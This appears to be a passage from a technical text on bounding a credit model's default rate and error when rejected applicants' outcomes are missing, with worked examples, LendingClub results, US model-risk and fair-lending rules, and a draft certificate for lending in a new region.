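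The credit industry calls filling in the missing outcomes *reject inference*. One method weights each approved loan by 1 divided by its probability of approval. Each low-income loan counts twice and each high-income loan once, which gives (2 × 300 + 100) / 3,000, or 23.3%. Another method trains a model on approved loans and uses it to label the rejected applicants. Here it would assign them the 30% default rate of approved low-income borrowers, which also gives 23.3%. Rambachan and colleagues note that researchers also adjust the approved borrowers' default rate by a rough factor before applying it to rejected applicants.

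Weighting works only if approval does not depend on the outcome once we know the recorded inputs. If S is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, the condition is

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X).

Suppose loan officers interviewed the low-income applicants and turned away many whose jobs seemed insecure, but did not record the reason. If half of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, 800 of the 2,000 low-income applicants were future defaulters. The officers approved 300 of those 800, or 37.5%, but 700 of the 1,200 future repayers, or 58.3%. The correct weights are therefore 2.67 for a defaulter and 1.71 for a repayer, instead of 2 for both. With these weights the overall rate is 30%, but the lender would need the rejected applicants' outcomes to calculate the weights. Statisticians call unrecorded information that affects both the decision and the outcome *unobserved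 confounding*.

Without assumptions, the default rate among the 3,000 applicants lies between 13.3% and 46.7%. With the sensitivity parameter from the third view set at Γ = 2, the range is 19.2% to 28.7%. This range excludes the true rate of 30% because the rejected applicants' odds of default were 2.33 times those of approved borrowers with similar incomes.

Differences between loan officers can narrow the range without a choice of Γ. Suppose the lender assigned low-income applicants at random to a lenient officer, who approved 80%, or a strict one, who approved 20%. Of the lenient officer's borrowers, 35% defaulted, which is 28% of all the applicants that officer interviewed. The 20% the officer rejected have no outcome, so the default rate among that officer's applicants lies between 28% and 48%. Because the assignment was random, the same range applies to all low-income applicants, and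 the overall rate lies between 22% and 35.3%. The method fails if the officer also affects repayment, for instance by setting different interest rates.

Rambachan and colleagues give a general framework for using such differences. The framework also covers proxy outcomes, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a credit card. A proxy helps if it matches the loan outcome equally often among approved and rejected applicants with the same inputs.

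### How assumed confounding changes a credit score

Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to 372,346 applications that the Australian bank received between July 2017 and July 2019, about a third of which it funded. They assumed that an unfunded applicant was at least as likely to default as a funded one with the same inputs, and at most G times as likely. G caps a ratio of probabilities, whereas Γ caps a ratio of odds, but the two ratios are almost the same when defaults are as rare as 2%.

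If p is the default rate among funded applicants of some kind and π the share of them that the bank funded, the highest possible default rate for that kind is

p · [ 1 + (1 − π)(G − 1) ].

The bank can use this upper limit as a cautious credit score. It ranks applicants differently from an ordinary score because it adds more risk where the bank has funded a smaller share of applicants. For example, suppose two kinds of applicant both have a 30% default rate among funded loans. With G = 2, the limit is 45% if the bank funded half of them, but 33% if it funded 90%.

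In the bank's data, if the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to the cautious score with G = 2 would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications. No repayment data support these reversals, which follow entirely from the assumption. The assumption may also be wrong for applicants who declined the bank's offer because they found a better one elsewhere, since they may be safer than those who accepted.

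Confounding also affects how accurate an existing score appears. An ordinary score had a mean squared error of 0.143 on funded loans. With G = 2, its error over all applications could range from 0.138 to 0.182. These levels are hard to interpret, because predicting 2% for every funded loan would give an error of only about 0.02. One extra default among applicants with score s changes the expected squared error by 1 − 2s, so the lower limit can fall only if some scores exceed one half. The score's predicted probabilities were therefore probably far too high.

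The comparison between income groups is more useful. The error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only at G = 1.69. The score can therefore be equally accurate for both groups only if some unfunded applicants are at least 69% more likely to default than similar funded ones.

### Tail risk when outcomes are missing

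Mansouri studies a model's largest errors instead of its average error. The measure is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. If L is the loss, between 0 and 1, and β the share of cases in the tail, then

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[ max(L − η, 0) ] / β },

where η is a cutoff between ordinary and large losses.

Suppose the lender's model predicts a 30% default rate for low-income applicants and 10% for high-income ones. The squared-error loss is then 0.81 for a high-income default, 0.49 for a low-income default, 0.09 for a low-income repayment and 0.01 for a high-income repayment. The worst 5% of the 3,000 applicants is 150 people, made up of the 100 high-income defaulters and 50 of the 300 known low-income defaulters, so their average loss is 0.70 whatever the rejected applicants would have done.

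The worst quarter, 750 cases, does depend on the rejected applicants. At Γ = 2, between 17.6% and 46.2% of them would have defaulted. CVaR is 0.53 at the maximum rate, where defaulters fill the whole tail, and 0.44 at the minimum, where the tail includes some repayers.

As in this example, the general calculation computes two losses for each hidden case, one if the applicant defaults and one if they repay. For the upper limit, it gives the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and for the lower limit, the lowest. Subtracting a cutoff and replacing negative values with zero never reverses the order of the two losses, so the same assignment is the most extreme at every cutoff. Mansouri proves that the resulting interval is *sharp*, meaning every value in it is consistent with the observed data and the chosen Γ.

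A certificate must also allow for sampling error. Mansouri's procedure estimates each applicant's probabilities of approval and default from other parts of the data, and corrects the main bias that errors in these estimates cause. With a chosen confidence, both ends of the interval are then within r of their true values, for every model in a chosen class at once:

r = (1/β) · [ 2C + 6B √( ln(4K/δ) / (2m) ) + Γ(Γ − 1) e_p² + (2Γ/π_min) e_p e_π ].

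Here C measures the flexibility of the model class, K is the number of parts into which the user splits the data, m is the size of the smallest part, and δ is the permitted probability of a sampling failure. The smallest approval probability is π_min, and B = 1 + 2Γ/π_min. The errors in the estimated default and approval probabilities must not exceed e_p and e_π, respectively, and the user must justify these two caps separately.

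This certificate would be vacuous for the lender. With two parts of 1,500 applications each, Γ = 2, π_min = 0.5, δ = 5% and the worst quarter as the tail, the second term alone adds 8.9 to r, although no loss can exceed 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 24 million applications.

A simpler version is much tighter but requires knowing the true default rate among approved applicants of each kind. It would widen the lender's interval from 0.44–0.53 to 0.31–0.66. In Mansouri's simulations of this version, the average width of the certified interval fell from 0.614 to 0.147 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, while the sharp interval inside it stayed 0.095 wide.

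### Results on LendingClub applications

Mansouri then compared three models on 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. A logistic regression that gave defaults double weight had the lowest average loss in the worst 5% on those loans, but the highest when the estimates covered all applicants.

| Model | Approved loans only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
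|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |
| Logistic regression, defaults weighted double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |

At Γ = 2, the boosting model's interval lies below the other two models' intervals. Its lead over ordinary logistic regression is no longer certain once Γ exceeds about 2.24.

These intervals are estimates rather than certificates because LendingClub made no loans to the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660, so overlap fails for almost half of the population. Their assumed default rates are extrapolated from people with higher scores, and Γ limits the distance from those unobserved rates.

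A low tail risk does not make a model useful either. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcomes, hidden or observed, so its tail risk is 0.25, lower than that of all three models.

Mansouri tested such intervals against known answers by hiding some of the outcomes of the 53,367 loans. In each of 20 trials, about 45% of outcomes remained visible, and defaults were less likely to be visible than repayments, so that the correct Γ was 3. The estimated intervals at Γ = 3 contained the true tail risk in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the size of the tail. Widening them to allow for sampling variation raised this to 19 or 20. With Γ wrongly set to 1, all 120 pairwise comparisons of the models gave a confident ranking, but 16 of these rankings were wrong. At Γ = 3, no rankings were wrong, but only 37 of the 120 comparisons gave one.

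### Which hidden outcomes are worth recovering?

If the interval is too wide for a decision, only new outcomes or stronger assumptions can narrow it. Mansouri ranks the hidden cases by

(range of possible default probabilities) × (difference in excess loss between default and repayment) / (cost of the outcome),

where excess loss is the part of the loss above the cutoff η. For a fixed model and cutoff, recovering outcomes in this order gives the greatest reduction in ambiguity for any budget. The proof is the same as for filling a knapsack with divisible goods, where one starts with the most valuable per kilogram.

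Suppose the cutoff is 0.25, Γ is 3, every outcome costs the same, and the model's predictions match the default rates among approved loans.

| Predicted default probability | Range allowed for hidden cases | Difference in excess loss | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% to 25% | 0.56 | 0.120 |
| 30% | 12.5% to 56.3% | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 0 | 0 |

Applicants with a 50% prediction are the most uncertain, but learning their outcomes doesn't help measure the squared error, which is 0.25 whether they repay or default. A lender that chose cases to investigate by uncertainty alone would waste its budget.

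In the experiment with hidden loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median 61% of the estimated ambiguity at the fixed cutoff, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%. When Mansouri retrained the model after each batch, the rule gave slightly lower tail risk on separate loans than random recovery (0.854 against 0.868) but slightly higher average error (0.136 against 0.135).

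The 16% figure for random recovery understates how much we can learn from a random sample. The calculation uses each recovered outcome only for that case and leaves the full range for everyone else. Mansouri acknowledges that an audit with known randomisation can identify more. Suppose the lender drew 160 of its 1,000 rejected applicants at random and 80 of them defaulted. By Hoeffding's inequality, the default rate among all 1,000 would be at most 59.7%, with 95% confidence. The rate for all 3,000 applicants would then be at most 33.2%, with no assumption about Γ.

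Either kind of recovery is easy only when the outcomes already exist, as when a hospital traces patients who went elsewhere for treatment. A rejected applicant has no repayment record, so the lender would have to offer loans to those 160 people, accept about 80 defaults and wait for the results. Those results would show how the applicants repay now rather than how they would have repaid when they first applied.

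## What credit regulation asks for and what a certificate can supply

Suppose the lender is a US bank that makes three-year personal loans. Before it opens in Region B, it has to consider its supervisors and fair-lending law as well as its profits. The main federal rules on credit models rely on documented judgement before a model is used and on comparison with outcomes afterwards. They do not require a bank to prove an upper limit on the model's error. A certificate could make the bank's judgement before use more precise, but the law also restricts which inputs the bank can use, and so which assumptions it can defend.

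### Supervisors' guidance on model risk

US bank supervisors use the term *model risk* for the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. Their current advice is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

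The guidance divides validation into three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness* covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it, when it has no outcomes from Region B to analyse. The agencies recognise that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and advise banks to consider analysing the new use and its limitations further. They also allow for a bank using a model before validation is complete, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as a cap on its use.

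A certificate may count as a model under this guidance. The definition covers complex methods that use statistical theory to turn data into estimates, but excludes simple arithmetic. Reweighting two income bands is probably simple enough to be excluded, but a certificate with weights estimated from forty fields probably counts as a model, so the bank would have to validate it too. The agencies also warn about models that rely on the same assumptions. If a bank certified ten regions by assuming covariate shift in each, one national recession could invalidate all ten certificates.

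The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same guidance and rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, 2026). The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of them. In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, under the name "super intelligence". Newsroom America described it as a resource for examiners that sets no new expectations for banks.

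One part of the mortgage market does have formal approval in advance. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under its rules, a third-party credit score model goes through an application, an initial review, an assessment of the score and an assessment of its effect on the buyers' business. This process approves a score for mortgage purchases across the market, whereas the bank needs to know how its own model will perform in one new region.

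### When the law requires a test against outcomes

Regulation B is binding, unlike the supervisors' guidance. It implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes it. The regulation defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions in the CFPB text:

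1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

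The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that these conditions determine only whether a system may use age as a predictive factor. A system that does not meet them can still be used, but it may consider age only to judge a specific element of creditworthiness. This definition therefore does not require a bank to validate a model that ignores age.

For a bank that does use age, the rules on borrowed systems address a situation close to the problem in Region B. A bank with no loan records of its own can buy a qualifying system from another company and begin with evidence from another population. Once it has "sufficient credit experience", it must validate the system on its own borrowers, and a system that fails loses its qualifying status for that bank. The regulation does not specify how many loans are sufficient. In the audit examples, the number needed for a 30% limit ranged from about 200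 to about 3,200.

The CFPB comment gives two examples of how to review a system after that. A lender could calculate the delinquency rate in each score interval or compare recent applicants with those used to validate the system. The first check would reveal label shift in Region B after a few dozen loans. The second, like the population stability index, uses no outcomes. A lender that used only the second check could follow one of the CFPB's examples and still miss a large rise in defaults.

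### Which inputs fair-lending law rules out

A qualifying scoring system may use age if it does not count age against applicants aged 62 or over. It may not use any other prohibited basis, such as race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status.

These restrictions can make covariate shift less plausible. Suppose that 20% of married low-income applicants default and 40% of unmarried ones do. Half of the low-income applicants at home are married, so the low-income default rate is 30%. If only a quarter are married in Region B, the low-income default rate there is 35%. The region's overall rate is then 25%, but reweighting by income gives 22%. Default rates for people with the same income and marital status have not changed, but the score cannot use marital status, so the change in the share of married applicants appears as conditional shift.

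The second view of certification has the same problem. Nastl and Hardt classed race as a causal or arguably causal feature for income, but a credit model could not use race even if its link to default were perfectly stable. The field for speaking English made the Californian income model more stable. Whether a credit model could use it is less clear, because language is not itself a prohibited basis but can stand in for national origin.

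A CFPB rule issued in April 2026 changed how the law treats such stand-ins by removing the *effects test* from Regulation B. Lenders had faced claims under this test, also called disparate impact, which can make a neutral practice unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others. The new commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), prohibits neutral criteria only when they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming people because of a protected characteristic. A bank that added a language field to make its predictions more stable would have a stronger defence than before.

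The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 but faces two lawsuits. Fair-housing groups and two analytics companies sued in May, arguing that the statute itself allows disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026), and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October. Disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that state discrimination laws have not changed. The bank's personal loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act unless a home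 secures them.

Certificates could affect groups unequally. As in Region C, a group with few past loans has a higher certified limit even if its members default no more often than others. A bank that lent only where it could certify a low limit would keep avoiding groups it had rarely served. If those groups differed in racial makeup, the policy might unintentionally harm one race more than another.

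Special purpose credit programmes lend to groups that might otherwise not get credit, and those loans can supply the outcomes missing from a bank's records. This has become harder under the new rule, which, according to Mondaq, no longer lets for-profit lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

### Explaining a decision to one applicant

A bank that rejects an applicant must also explain why. According to the CFPB (2024), the bank must state specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. This duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it did not end when the CFPB withdrew one of its circulars on complex algorithms in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

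A certificate cannot supply the reasons for rejecting a particular applicant, because it describes an average over a population. Building the certificate's caution into individual scores can even make those reasons harder to give. For example, a bank that used the cautious score from Rambachan and colleagues could reject an applicant mainly because it had funded few similar people. An honest notice from the bank would arguably have to list that as a principal reason, although the applicant could do nothing about it.

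The table summarises what each rule asks for. None of them asks for a proved limit on error.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What the bank does before outcomes arrive | What it does with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk guidance | No | Assesses and documents design, data and assumptions | Compares them with the model's outputs |
| Regulation B, scores that use age | Yes | Validates by accepted statistical methods, or borrows a qualifying system | Validates a borrowed system on its own borrowers |
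| Regulation B, prohibited inputs | Yes | Leaves them out of the score | Nothing further |
| Reasons for rejection | Yes | Gives specific principal reasons to each rejected applicant | Nothing further |

### A draft certificate for Region B

A certificate fits most naturally in the bank's assessment of conceptual soundness. It would replace a general statement, such as "the new region resembles our existing market", with a numerical assumption that a named person has to defend.

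The bank loses money if more than 30% of loans default, so the certificate should state how much worse Region B could be before that happens. Hoeffding's inequality puts the home default rates at no more than 34.3% in the low-income band and 14.3% in the high-income band, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. If the odds of default in Region B are up to 1.21 times as high, the limits become 38.7% and 16.8%. With 60% of applicants in the low band, the overall limit is

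0.6 × 38.7% + 0.4 × 16.8% = 29.9%.

The bank can therefore allow a factor of at most about 1.21. More home loans could raise this limit, but never above the 1.56 calculated earlier ignoring sampling error.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | People who apply for a three-year personal loan in Region B during 2027, at most 60% of them in the low-income band |
| Model | Predicts repayment for everyone, so the bank approves every applicant |
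| Loss | 1 if the borrower defaults during the three years, 0 otherwise |
| Claim | The default rate is at most 30% |
| Confidence | 95%, over the random draw of the 2,000 home loans |
| Assumption about the data | The home loans are independent draws from the bank's home applicants |
| Assumption about Region B | In each income band, the odds of default are at most 1.21 times those at home |
| Who vouches for the calculation | The bank's model validation team |
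| Who vouches for Region B | The head of regional credit, in writing, after challenge by an independent expert |
| When to refuse or withdraw it | Nobody will sign for the factor of 1.21; the low-income share exceeds 60%; the bank changes its interest rate, loan terms or approval rule; a large local employer closes |
| Cap on use | 200 loans, until outcomes justify more |
| Date of the test | 31 March 2030, if the bank makes the 200 loans by 31 March 2027 |

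Separating the two signatures matters because the validation team can check the inequality but has no data on defaults in Region B. The second signature suits the guidance's idea of *effective challenge*, which calls for critics with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed.

The certificate should also show what happens if its assumption about Region B is wrong. The next table gives the 95% limits under the main alternatives.

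| Assumption about Region B | Upper limit on the default rate |
|---|---|
| Each income band defaults at its home rate (covariate shift) | 26.3% |
| The odds of default are at most 1.21 times as high | 29.9% |
| The odds of default are at most 1.5 times as high | 34.4% |
| The squared Hellinger distance from home is at most 0.01 | 35.5% |
| The true labels are no worse than the best income-based critic | 36.1% |
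| The odds of default are at most twice as high | 40.6% |
| Label shift | 70.5% |
| None | 100% |

Reweighting all the loans together would give a slightly lower limit of 25.3% under covariate shift. Separate limits for the two bands are more useful here because they also work for every value of the odds factor.

Only the first two rows would justify opening in Region B, and the evidence for them is weak. The bank's city and rural branches have the same default rate in each income band, which supports them. But in the LendingClub data from Shoeibi and colleagues, the odds of default rose by a factor of 1.64 in three years. Even if late outcomes explain half of that rise, the other half would be more than this certificate allows. The marital status example also violates the assumption because it raises the odds in the low-income band by a factor of 1.26, although the overall default rate of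 25% would still be acceptable.

A careful head of credit might therefore refuse to sign. A refusal would not show that Region B is a bad place to lend, since the true default rate could still be 22%. The bank could still make the 200 loans as an audit, because the cap limits its losses whatever the default rate is.

### Reading the result before the last loan ends

The bank can set its rules for the audit now, using the binomial distribution with 95% confidence in each direction:

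| Defaults among the 200 loans | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | The default rate is at most 30%, whether or not the original assumption was true |
| 49 to 71 | The audit does not settle the question |
| 72 or more | The default rate is above 30%, and the bank withdraws the certificate |

The audit can't confirm the 30% limit until nearly every loan has ended, but the bank may learn of a bad result much sooner. The number of defaults can only rise, so once it reaches 49 the audit can no longer confirm the limit, and once it reaches 72 the certificate has failed. The bank can check the total every week without raising its false-alarm rate, because if the total reaches either threshold early, the final total will too.

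If label shift holds, about 104 of the 200 borrowers will default. In the earlier example of three-year loans, half of the eventual defaults came in the first year. At that pace, the bank would see about 52 defaults in the first year, so by early 2028, two years before the scheduled test, it could already rule out confirmation.

The audit treats the first 200 borrowers as a random sample of Region B's applicants, but people whom other lenders have turned down may be the first to apply to a new one. The bank can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of residents to apply, but the result will still describe only those who accept.
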